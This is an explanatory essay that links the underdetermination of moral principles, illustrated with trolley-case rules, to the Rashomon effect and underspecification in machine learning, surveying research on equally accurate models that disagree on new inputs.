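# Underspecification and the Rashomon effect as a model for underdetermined moral principles

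## Fitting moral principles to verdicts, with a small example

Someone who has judged a number of cases often wants to know the principle behind the judgments. Suppose this person thinks it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, but permissible to divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one. They might look for a general rule that yields both answers, then work out what it implies for a case they have never considered. John Rawls set out an early version of this procedure in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry calls the method that grew out of his work the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person using that method looks for principles that accommodate, explain and extend their considered judgments about cases.

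Machine learning has a similar problem. Engineers fit a model to labelled examples and then use it on unlabelled inputs. Researchers have found that many models can match the same examples equally well and still disagree on new inputs, which they discuss under the names "Rashomon effect" and "underspecification". It is not obvious whether moral principles have the same problem. A small example with exact counts makes it easier to see what would have to be true for them to have it.

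### Verdicts, principles and fit

A *verdict* is a judgment that a particular act in a described case is wrong or permissible. A *principle* is a general rule that takes the features of a case and returns a verdict. Philosophers also use "judgment" for considered judgments about general standards, but a verdict here always concerns a single case.

Powers argues in *Moral Overfitting* that many ethicists already work in this format. On Powers's account, a moral model takes descriptive facts about a case as input and outputs a prediction about right and wrong, and ethicists usually have some input-output pairs in mind before they build a model. For example, a doctor could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five sick ones. Any acceptable model should return "wrong" for this case, so the ethicist adjusts the model until it does.

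The requirement that a principle return a verdict is stricter than it sounds. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) examined methods that compress large sets of preference judgments into short lists of principles in ordinary language. They applied the same list in two ways, with a language model as judge and by majority vote, and the two agreed only 73% of the time. A list such as "respect consent" and "save more lives" is not yet a rule, because it doesn't specify what happens when the items conflict. The principles below have no such gap, so any trouble they cause has a different source.

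*Fit* is the share of the given verdicts that a principle reproduces. Rawls asked for perfect fit. He defined an "explication" of a group's considered judgments as a set of principles that, if a competent person applied them to the same cases, would lead to the same judgment in each case. On his account, the only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to produce a considered judgment that it contradicts or fails to cover. He required more before calling a principle justified, including some capacity to settle new and difficult cases, but fit comes first and is the requirement that resembles training a model.

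### The running example

In each case an agent harms one person in order to save several others. Four yes/no features describe the case:

- M: the harm is the means of rescue, as opposed to a side effect.
- P: the agent pushes the victim by hand.
- C: the victim consents.
- E: the agent is a railway employee.

M and P come from experimental psychology. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, asked people about trolley cases that varied in whether the agent intends the harm as a means and whether the agent uses "personal force", meaning that the force striking the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Personal force is a little wider than P. It includes a shove with a pole, and also a collision, which the example will count as a push. Most people would expect C to matter and E not to.

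Four yes/no features make 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible cases. Suppose our judge has given verdicts on the eight cases where M and P have the same value, so the agent either pushes the victim and uses the harm as the means, or does neither. The judge says "wrong" exactly when M holds and C does not, which gives two verdicts of "wrong" and six of "permissible".

The two best-known trolley cases have the same gap in the evidence. In the footbridge dilemma, the agent pushes a man (P) and uses his body to stop the trolley (M). In the switch dilemma, the agent does neither. Greene and colleagues note that most people approve of the act in the switch dilemma and disapprove of the one on the footbridge, but nobody can tell from these two cases alone which feature accounts for the difference. Finding out requires cases that have one feature without the other. In the *loop* dilemma, the side track curves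 back to the main line, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man standing there, so M holds without P. In *obstacle collide*, the agent has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off it on the way, so P holds without M.

Rawls would have objected to the material, since in 1951 he excluded all judgments about hypothetical cases. Using only real cases would not help much, because any two features that always occur together in the judged cases will produce the same gap, and real life has many such pairs.

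Four short principles fit all eight verdicts:

- R1: the act is wrong when M and not C.
- R2: the act is wrong when P and not C.
- R3: the act is wrong when M and P and not C.
- R4: the act is wrong when (M or P) and not C.

Where M and P have the same value, "M", "P", "M and P" and "M or P" all have that value too, so the four principles give the same verdict. By contrast, the rule "always permissible" matches six of the eight verdicts (75%), as does "wrong when M", which fails in the two cases where the victim consents.

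On the other eight cases the four principles come apart:

| M | P | C | E | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | wrong | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| yes | no | no | yes | wrong | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| no | yes | no | no | permissible | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| no | yes | no | yes | permissible | wrong | permissible | wrong |
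| yes | no | yes | no | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| yes | no | yes | yes | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| no | yes | yes | no | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| no | yes | yes | yes | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |

All four principles permit the act when there is consent. Without consent, R1 and R2 disagree in every case. R1 forbids diverting the trolley in the loop dilemma and permits the collision on the narrow footbridge, while R2 does the reverse. R3 permits all four acts without consent, and R4 forbids them all. All four principles fit every case judged so far, so two people could hold different ones with equal support from those cases and still disagree about others.

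### How many rules fit

Many other rules are possible besides these four. A yes/no rule over *n* possible cases amounts to a list of *n* answers, one per case, so there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible rules, or 65,536 for 16 cases. Each verdict on a distinct case fixes one answer and halves the number of rules that still fit, so 2<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> rules remain after *k* such verdicts. With 16 cases and 8 verdicts, 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules remain.

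Most of the 256 look silly. One agrees with R3 except that it condemns harm as a means without a push or consent when the agent works for the railway. Nobody would propose it, although it fits all eight verdicts.

The derivation counts only distinct cases. A thousand more stories in which M and P coincide would fall into the same eight types, so *k* would stay at 8 and all 256 rules would still fit. Adding detail to the descriptions increases the number of rules that fit. A fifth yes/no feature doubles the number of possible cases to 32, and if the eight verdicts settle only eight of those, 2<sup>24</sup> rules fit, or nearly 17 million.

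Perfect fit alone gives no information about an unjudged case. For each of the eight unjudged cases, 128 of the 256 rules return "wrong" and 128 return "permissible", so picking a rule at random is the same as tossing a coin for every new case.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied the same set-up on a larger scale in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). They used yes/no rules over seven features, which gives 128 possible inputs, and trained neural networks on 64 of them. These labelled inputs were the *training data*, the examples a learner uses to arrive at a model. There are 2<sup>64</sup> rules, about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, that fit all the training data. A learner that picks at random among these rules does no better than chance on the remaining 64 inputs, as the small example suggests.

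Neural networks can do much better than chance, at least when the rule behind the labels is simple. They do so because of their *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner end up with one of several models that fit the data equally well. Mingard and colleagues measured this bias by setting a network's weights at random, before any training, and recording which rule the network computed. Simple rules turned up vastly more often than complex ones. For a common type of network, the probability of a rule with complexity *K* is at most roughly 2<sup>−*aK*+*b*</sup>, where *a* and *b* are constants. The number of rules grows exponentially with complexity, so without a bias of about that strength, nearly all the probability would go to complex rules. When the researchers weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, the networks still fitted the training data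 perfectly but made more mistakes on new inputs if the target rule was simple. If the target was very complex, networks did badly with either bias. Averaged over all possible targets, no bias does better than any other, so a bias towards simplicity helps only where the truth is fairly simple.

Something similar happens without any further training. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4, now an old language model, labelled examples in a prompt. When both a simple rule and a more complex one fitted the examples, GPT-4's answers on a new input matched the simple rule, and they matched the complex rule only when the simple one didn't fit.

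A bias towards simplicity favours some rules over others, but it doesn't necessarily single one out. Mingard and colleagues trained networks 1,000 times on the same data from different random starting weights, and the runs ended in many different rules, all with no training errors. The number that fixes such random choices is called the *seed*, and it can control more than the starting weights. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a "shuffle seed" set the order in which training ran through 200,000 strings of parentheses. The models could learn either that brackets must nest properly or just that there must be as many opening brackets as closing ones. Only strings such as ")(", which satisfy the second rule but not the first, could show which rule a model had learned.

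People who look for moral principles also have inductive biases, most obviously a preference for short principles. One of Rawls's requirements is that, other things being equal, an explication is better the fewer principles it uses. R1 to R4 tie by that measure, since each is a single principle. Counting the features each one mentions narrows the choice to R1 and R2, which mention two each, while R3 and R4 mention three. But R1 and R2 are the pair that contradict each other in every unjudged case without consent.

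### What a held-out test can and cannot separate

A *held-out test* is a standard check on whether a machine learning model has learned something beyond its training data. It evaluates the model on cases drawn at random from the same source as the training cases but not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from that source.

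In the running example, the source supplies only cases in which M and P coincide. Suppose we train on six of the eight judged cases and hold back the other two. The six verdicts leave 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 rules that fit, and only 256 of these also get both held-out cases right, so the test eliminates three quarters of the candidates. But R1, R2, R3 and R4 all pass, whichever two cases we hold back, because they return the same verdict wherever M and P agree. A larger test from the same source would not separate them, because the contract covers only the eight kinds of case that the source supplies, and the principles disagree only outside those.

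Powers doubts that ethicists should adopt held-out tests, arguing that it is unclear which verdicts to hold back and whether ethics has enough good ones to spare. These are fair practical worries, but the example has a different problem, which even unlimited verdicts from the same source would not fix.

The count of 256 shows, without any findings about trained models, that rival principles can fit the same eight verdicts, whether the learner is a philosopher or a network. But the count treats all 256 rules alike, and no actual learner does. It therefore leaves open whether learners with real biases, given the same evidence, end up with rules that differ on cases anyone cares about. Researchers can test this for networks by training the same model many times and comparing the results. They can't rerun a person's moral education this way, so applying their findings to moral principles takes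 a further argument.

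## The Rashomon effect, or many models with nearly equal error

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described training a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions. All had about the same error on test data, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs relate to the outcome.

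Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four people witness the same violent incident and tell very different stories about it in court. He defined it as many different equations in a class having about the same minimum error rate. It can occur without neural networks, as in his simplest example, linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. An analyst who wants to use only five of 30 variables can choose from about 140,000 sets, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so three analysts who each found a different equation would disagree almost entirely about which variables matter.

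Breiman meant this as a warning to other statisticians, who fit a model, checked the fit and then drew conclusions about the process behind the data. A good fit can't support those conclusions if a rival model fits equally well and leads to different ones. Someone who fits R2 to the eight verdicts and concludes that pushing is what makes the act wrong makes the same mistake.

### The Rashomon set

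"About the same" error is vague. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a formal definition. Their *Rashomon set* depends on a class *F* of models, a reference model *f*<sub>ref</sub> and a tolerance *ε*. It contains every model in the class whose expected error is at most *ε* above that of the reference:

*R*(*ε*) = { *f* in *F* : error(*f*) ≤ error(*f*<sub>ref</sub>) + *ε* }

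The reference is often the most accurate model in the class, but it can also be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for predicting how severe an injury is. "Expected" means averaged over the population that the cases come from. Nobody can observe that average directly, so researchers estimate it from a sample.

In the running example, error is the share of the eight verdicts that a rule gets wrong, or one minus its fit. The same eight verdicts give very different sets depending on the three choices:

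| Model class | Reference | Tolerance | Rules in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four short principles | R1 | 0 | 4 |
| All rules that ignore E | R1 | 0 | 16 |
| All rules over the four features | R1 | 0 | 256 |
| All rules over the four features | R1 | 1/8 | 2,304 |
| All rules over the four features | "always permissible" | 0 | 9,472 |

Ignoring E leaves eight kinds of case, and the verdicts settle four of them, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 rules fit. With a tolerance of 1/8, a rule may match all eight verdicts or miss any one of them. Each of these nine possibilities can be combined with any of the 256 ways to answer the unjudged cases, so the set has 9 × 256 = 2,304 rules. In the last row the tolerance is zero again, but the reference gets two verdicts wrong, so a rule qualifies if it misses at most two. There are 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 ways to do that, which gives 37 × 256 = 9,472 rules.

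One way to avoid depending on a reference is to set a fixed limit on error. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) calls the set of models within that limit an "anchored" Rashomon set. The paper also defines the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of the class that belongs to the set. This ratio can stay the same even as the number of models in the set grows. If we require perfect fit, 256 of the 65,536 rules qualify, or 1 in 256. Adding a fifth feature raises the count to nearly 17 million, but the class grows by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1 in 256.

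For some model classes, a computer can list the whole set. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for a dataset about criminal defendants. (A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions about their features.) Nobody can list the whole set for neural networks of a realistic size, so researchers train many networks and keep the ones within the tolerance. They can miss any part of the set that their training procedure doesn't reach.

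### Ambiguity and discrepancy

A Rashomon set can be large even if its members agree on nearly every input. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun introduced two measures of how much the models in a set disagree with a reference model. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the reference model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of inputs on which any single model disagrees with it. If a court uses the reference model, ambiguity is the share of defendants who would get a different prediction from at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the share whose predictions would change if the court switched to the model that disagrees with the reference model most often.

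Marx and colleagues applied both measures to COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that researchers use to predict reoffending. They looked at linear models at most 1% less accurate than the best one. One of these models gave a different prediction from the best model for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of the defendants, at least one of these models gave a different prediction from the best model.

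In the running example, we use R1 as the reference and the eight unjudged cases as the inputs. R2 contradicts R1 in the four cases without consent, R3 contradicts it in two of these, and R4 in the other two. Ambiguity and discrepancy are therefore both 4/8. They are equal only because R2 contradicts R1 in every case where R3 or R4 does. Without R2, ambiguity stays at 4/8, since R3 and R4 together still contradict R1 in all four cases, but discrepancy falls to 2/8. Among all 256 rules, both measures are 8/8, because one of those rules matches every verdict and reverses R1 in every unjudged case.

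The choice of reference can hide some disagreement, so *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of models in the set. With yes/no verdicts, comparing every pair doesn't change ambiguity as long as the reference is in the set, because if two rules disagree about a case, one of them must also disagree with the reference. But it can raise discrepancy. In the list without R2, R3 and R4 each contradict R1 in at most two cases but contradict each other in four.

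Marx and colleagues measured disagreement on the same kind of data they used to measure error. Here that would be the eight judged cases, where rules with perfect fit can't disagree. If we allow one mismatch, then for each verdict some of the 2,304 rules get it wrong, so ambiguity on the judged cases is 8/8. Discrepancy is only 1/8 because no rule may miss more than one verdict.

When two yes/no models disagree about a case, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that make few errors can therefore disagree about only a few cases, but two models that are each wrong 35% of the time could disagree about as many as 70% of cases.

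### How often real models disagree

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) compares real models with a limit of this kind, extended to any number of models by counting pairs. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error rate, total disagreement is greatest when the errors fall as evenly as possible across people, and lower when the models tend to be wrong about the same people.

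Singh and Castillo's data covered about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia between 2010 and 2019, with 43 features for each. Each model adds up points for the features and predicts that the person will return to prison for a new crime within five years if the total reaches a threshold. They allowed only models in which a risk factor never lowers the score. They searched for models that were within one percentage point of the best error they had found and whose error rates differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs with different seeds produced 78 models, which they tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

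Two models picked at random from the pool agreed about a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The models that the search started from were wrong about 35% of the people in the test set, and if all 78 were wrong that often, the formula would guarantee only about 54% agreement between pairs. The points that the models gave to the same feature varied widely, so they were not near-copies of each other. They mostly disagreed about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

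All the models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so ambiguity was about 30%, compared with 44% for COMPAS. Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to overlapping errors. They suggest that their extra requirements may have contributed, because earlier studies had restricted models only by their error. The 30% and 44% figures are not directly comparable, because Marx and colleagues computed theirs over every eligible linear model, while Singh and Castillo used a sample of 78 models, and adding models to a set can raise ambiguity but never lower it.

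### Number, predictions and features

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of multiplicity in a set of equally accurate models: the number of models, how much their predictions differ, and how much they rely on different features even when their predictions agree. They wanted to know whether the three occur together.

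They trained networks in pools of 100 on five datasets. In some pools the networks differed only in their starting weights, in others only in the order of the training examples, and in others only in *dropout*, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. In a fourth kind of pool, all three varied. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a tolerance of the best in the pool, trying tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

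The number of models was a poor guide to disagreement. On the three datasets without images, varying the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the tolerance, because accuracy differed more from run to run. Yet those networks had the highest ambiguity. Varying the order of examples or the dropout left more networks, and they agreed more. Ambiguity also depended on the task. It reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which the networks were about 86% accurate, but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures on which they were about 93% accurate. A single dissenting network is enough for a picture to count as ambiguous, so 50% is less serious than it sounds. Still, the results show why we can't infer how much trained models will disagree from the number of rules that fit, whether it is 256 or 17 million.

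Apicella and colleagues also estimated which features each network relied on. On the datasets without images, the most important features of networks that gave the same answer generally overlapped least when the starting weights had varied. The researchers caution that these estimates don't establish how a network works internally.

Rudin and colleagues used a more direct method on models that predict whether people will default on a loan. They trained seven kinds of model, with accuracies between 70% and 74%. For four of them, they scrambled one feature at a time and recorded the increase in loss, a measure of the model's error. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of the boosted trees model by 18% but that of the logistic regression model by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much of their available credit people used raised the logistic regression model's loss by 23% and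 had no effect on a third model.

R1 and R2 also differ in this way, but the difference has no practical effect until a case separates M from P. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that choose a series of actions. The researchers verified that several of these models behaved identically, then found that they relied on different features. When conditions changed, the models' behaviour diverged.

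### What makes the set larger

One cause of the Rashomon effect is noise in the labels, meaning that the features don't fully determine the outcome. Two prisoners with identical records may have different outcomes, and no model that uses only the records can predict both correctly. Every model therefore makes errors, and two models can make the same number of errors but about different people.

Rudin and colleagues describe a less direct effect of noise. It makes error on the training data a less reliable guide to error on new data, so complex models are more likely to *overfit*, meaning that they match accidents in the training data and lose accuracy elsewhere. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is nearly as good as the best. In the running example, the counterpart to noise is a mistake by the judge. If we think the judge may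 have made one mistake, we have no reason to insist on a perfect fit, and the set grows from 256 rules to 2,304.

Correlated features also enlarge the set, because a model can use one in place of another. M and P are the extreme example, since they always coincide in the judged cases. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, suspected a similar substitution in models that identify which object in a traffic scene caused a car's action. They kept every model that performed at least 95% as well as the best of its type, which left all 100 of their tree-based models and 32 of their 116 neural networks. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the models' average agreement in ranking the features by importance was 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. Interchangeable features could explain the low agreement, but so could networks having more parameters than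 the task needs, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

A richer model class also leaves more room for disagreement. Albini and colleagues proved this for models that forecast a series of future values. A limit on average error restricts only the total, so almost all of a model's error can fall at one point. If the class is rich enough to include every pattern of errors with an acceptable total, two models in the set can differ at any chosen point by as much as that total allows. In experiments with 19 network designs on 11 datasets, models with nearly equal error sometimes predicted changes in opposite directions.

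Finally, the set is larger when there are few data. If our judge also condemned the act in the loop dilemma, that verdict would leave only 128 of the 256 rules and exclude R2 and R3. Repeated verdicts on the same kinds of case help only if the judge sometimes makes mistakes, which the repetition can reveal.

When labels are noisy, a small sample also makes it hard to tell which model is better. If a model is correct for about 65% of people, its accuracy measured on a sample of 1,881 has a standard error of about one percentage point, so another model's one-point lead may be due to chance.

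### Simple models in a large set

Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's own Rashomon effect makes the dilemma disappear for many datasets, because if there are many different good models, some are likely to be simple.

In the mathematical argument, models are points in a space, and two models are close if their outputs are similar. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within some distance *δ*. Small decision trees, for example, can often approximate large ones. Suppose also that the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a ball of radius *δ* around some complex model. The simple model near it lies inside the ball, so it is also in the Rashomon set, and its error is nearly as low as the complex model's. If several separate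 balls fit inside the set, each contains a different simple model.

In the loan data, for example, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with only seven end points that was about 72% accurate, close to the best of the complex models. Rudin calls a model "simple" if it could fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes computer-optimised decision trees. She thinks Breiman had only linear models and cruder trees in mind, and that his computers were too slow to find better trees.

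Rudin's claim is about noisy, mostly tabular data, such as records used to predict loan defaults, illness or crime. It does not extend to recognising images or processing language, where the input largely determines the right answer and very complex neural networks do far better than simple models.

Even where the argument applies, it shows only that the set contains simple models, not that it contains just one. A larger set is guaranteed to contain more of them. In the running example, R1 and R2 already tie, although the verdicts have no noise and Rudin's explanation doesn't cover them.

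## Underspecification, or equal test scores and different behaviour on new inputs

A Rashomon set can include models that no training run would ever produce, and engineers care more about the models their own training might produce. D'Amour and colleagues therefore defined *underspecification* as a property of a training procedure, or "pipeline", which covers every step of training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with equally good held-out scores.

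In the running example, suppose a program searches for a rule that fits the eight verdicts, trying rules with the fewest features first and M before P. It returns R1 every time, although 256 rules fit. If the program instead shuffles the features before each run, it returns R1 in half of its runs and R2 in the other half. Both rules pass every held-out test from the same source, so only the second program is underspecified.

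The first program gives a single answer only because of the order of the letters, which is no reason to think that using someone as a means matters more than pushing them. An engineer who always sets the random seed to 42 also gets one model every time, and that choice is just as arbitrary. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a common belief that 42 beats other seeds, but none of the five seeds tested was consistently better across tasks.

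Real networks also differ in this way. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes training data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule, much like the rules that brackets must balance in number or nest properly. LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule from these data. Transformers, the type behind current language models, learned different rules depending on the seed and the training settings, so their behaviour on new inputs varied from run to run.

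### Failing alike and failing differently

Underspecification is only one reason why a model with a good held-out score may do badly on new inputs. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. Some of the cows are half hidden, so the grass helps to identify them. A model that uses the background will then classify more held-out photographs correctly than a model that uses only the animal's shape, but it will miss cows on beaches. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure. The model with the best held-out score must do badly on the new inputs, so choosing models by that score leads to worse performance on them.

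Now suppose that every cow in the photographs is in full view. Shape and background then predict equally well, and the held-out test can't distinguish a model that uses shape from one that uses background. If the engineer gets the model that misses cows on beaches, the failure is due to underspecification, because another model with the same test score would have found them.

To tell structural failure from underspecification, researchers train the model several times, changing only the random seed. If the failure is structural, the runs should all fail in the same way, because each approaches the same best-scoring solution. If the pipeline is underspecified, some runs may fail where others succeed.

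If the runs fail differently, the held-out score clearly didn't determine how they would behave. Shared failures are harder to interpret, because they may be structural or may come from a bias that the runs have in common. For example, the program that tries M before P would return R1 in every run. If R2 were the right rule, all the runs would make the same mistake about the loop dilemma, even though R2 fits the verdicts just as well. D'Amour and colleagues treat changing the seed as a conservative test, since varying other arbitrary choices in the pipeline could reveal more variation.

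The same problem occurs when a programming task, rather than a training procedure, is underspecified. For *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers collected ten programs from a language model for each ambiguous task. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. Someone who saw only those programs would have had no sign that the task could be read another way.

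A structural failure can also look like underspecification. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) describe how the two differ on a plot of held-out accuracy (horizontal) against accuracy on new inputs (vertical), where each point is a model. Underspecification gives a vertical line, because the models have equal held-out accuracy but different accuracy on new inputs. A structural failure, which they call misspecification, gives a line that slopes downwards.

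They started from ten pretrained networks for a medical imaging task and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. When they pooled all ten networks and plotted only the models trained for ten passes, they got a vertical line. When they plotted each network separately and included the shorter runs, accuracy on new inputs usually fell as held-out accuracy rose. So researchers who sample too narrow a range of models can see a vertical line and miss a structural failure. They also found downward slopes, to different extents, on four of five further datasets.

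### Early infections and the size of an epidemic

The simplest example that D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of *N* people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who have it (*I*) and those who have recovered. Two parameters govern it: *β*, the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and *D*, the average number of days a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

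d*I*/d*t* = *β* (*S*/*N*) *I* − *I*/*D*

The first term is the rate of new infections and the second is the rate of recoveries. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − 1/*D*) *I*. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but every pair of *β* and *D* that gives the same rate fits those counts equally well.

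The height of the peak depends on the product *βD* instead, which is the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. Infections stop growing when *S*/*N* has fallen to 1/(*βD*). If we write *x* for *βD*, the share of the population infected at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln *x*)/*x*. Here are three pairs that all give a growth rate of 0.1 per day:

| *D* (days) | *β* | *β* − 1/*D* | *βD* | Infected at the peak |
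|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 30% |

The last pair predicts a peak about 70 times as high as the first. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that parameters that fitted the early data equally well gave forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude. An optimiser that adjusts *β* and *D* until they fit will stop at one of these pairs, and which one depends on its starting values.

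The correct pair is among those that fit, so the failure isn't structural. The early counts could be perfectly accurate, so it isn't due to noise either. More early counts wouldn't help, just as more stories in which M and P coincide wouldn't separate R1 from R2. A forecaster needs either counts from later in the epidemic or other information, such as a clinical study of how long patients stay infectious. The study would fix *D*, and the growth rate would then fix *β*. The same problem occurs in wind power forecasting. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2026) describes models that are equally accurate six hours ahead but can diverge at 24 hours.

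### Three checks against noise

Nobody can write down the equivalent of *β* − 1/*D* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues had to look for underspecification by experiment. They used the same pipeline to train sets of models with nearly the same held-out scores, then ran stress tests on them to check behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover.

Some variation is inevitable in such an experiment, because two training runs never give the same network and any finite test adds chance variation. D'Amour and colleagues used three checks to decide whether the variation mattered. They asked whether it was large compared with the variation in held-out scores. They also asked whether the held-out score predicted it, because engineers could then keep the model with the best score. Finally, they asked whether the models differed systematically rather than making scattered mistakes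 on different inputs.

Their genetic experiment shows why predictability matters. Genetic variants that lie close together are usually inherited together, so a model that predicts a person's risk from their genes can use one variant as a stand-in for its neighbours. The choice of stand-in makes little difference within the population that supplied the data, but in other populations the same variants may occur together less often. The researchers built 1,000 predictors that used different stand-ins and tested them in the original population and in others. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Choosing the predictor that scored best in the original population would have been little better than choosing one at random for use elsewhere.

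In the image experiment, the researchers trained 50 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

But average accuracy on the pixelated photographs was only 19.7%. All the classifiers lost roughly 56 points, and their scores differed by only a few points. Underspecification explains those small differences, but not the large drop common to all the classifiers.

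The same classifiers disagreed about individual photographs more often than their average scores suggest. Two of them gave different labels to 16% of the standard photographs and to 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and in unusual places. On standard photographs of the kinds of object that ObjectNet also contains, they disagreed 24.5% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with 51%. Some of the rise from 24.5% to 51% may reflect lower accuracy, because classifiers that make more mistakes can disagree more often.

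The best evidence for systematic differences comes from language models. The researchers pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, with five different seeds, then trained each of the five versions 20 times on a specific task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, which gave 100 models per task. They measured how closely each model's answers about an occupation tracked the share of women who work in it. Models with similar held-out scores varied widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. Models from the same pretraining run resembled each other more than models from different runs. Scattered mistakes wouldn't produce that pattern, so the pretraining seed had affected a general tendency.

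D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in medical imaging and in predictions from health records. The count of 256 rules left open whether learners with strong biases of their own, given the same evidence, can still end up with models that differ on cases people care about. These experiments show that they can, at least when the learners are neural networks.

### How much of the variation is luck

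One criticism of experiments that vary the random seed is that differences in held-out scores can exaggerate differences in quality between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The highest-scoring run beat the lowest-scoring one by 1.4 percentage points on the test photographs. Jordan then split the test photographs into two halves. If some runs were really better, those that did best on one half should also have done well on the other. But the best quarter of the runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

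Nearly all of the variation was therefore luck with a particular set of test photographs. In the experiment with 60,000 runs, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of the models' true accuracy was only 0.033 points. For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan also derived a formula for how much scores should vary by luck. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that when 30% of them give a certain answer, that answer is right about 30% of the time. If all runs have the same true error rate *e*, the variance of their scores on *n* test cases is then about *e*/(2*n*). With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test cases, the scores of equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points.

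This supports half of what D'Amour and colleagues claimed, since models that differ only in their seed are even closer to equal on familiar inputs than their scores suggest. It also makes raw disagreement weaker evidence that models have learned different rules. Jordan found that the runs' mistakes were almost independent, so knowing that a run had mislabelled one photograph didn't help to predict its other mistakes. Two classifiers can disagree in this way about 16% of photographs without having learned rules that differ as R1 and R2 do, which is why the check for systematic differences matters.

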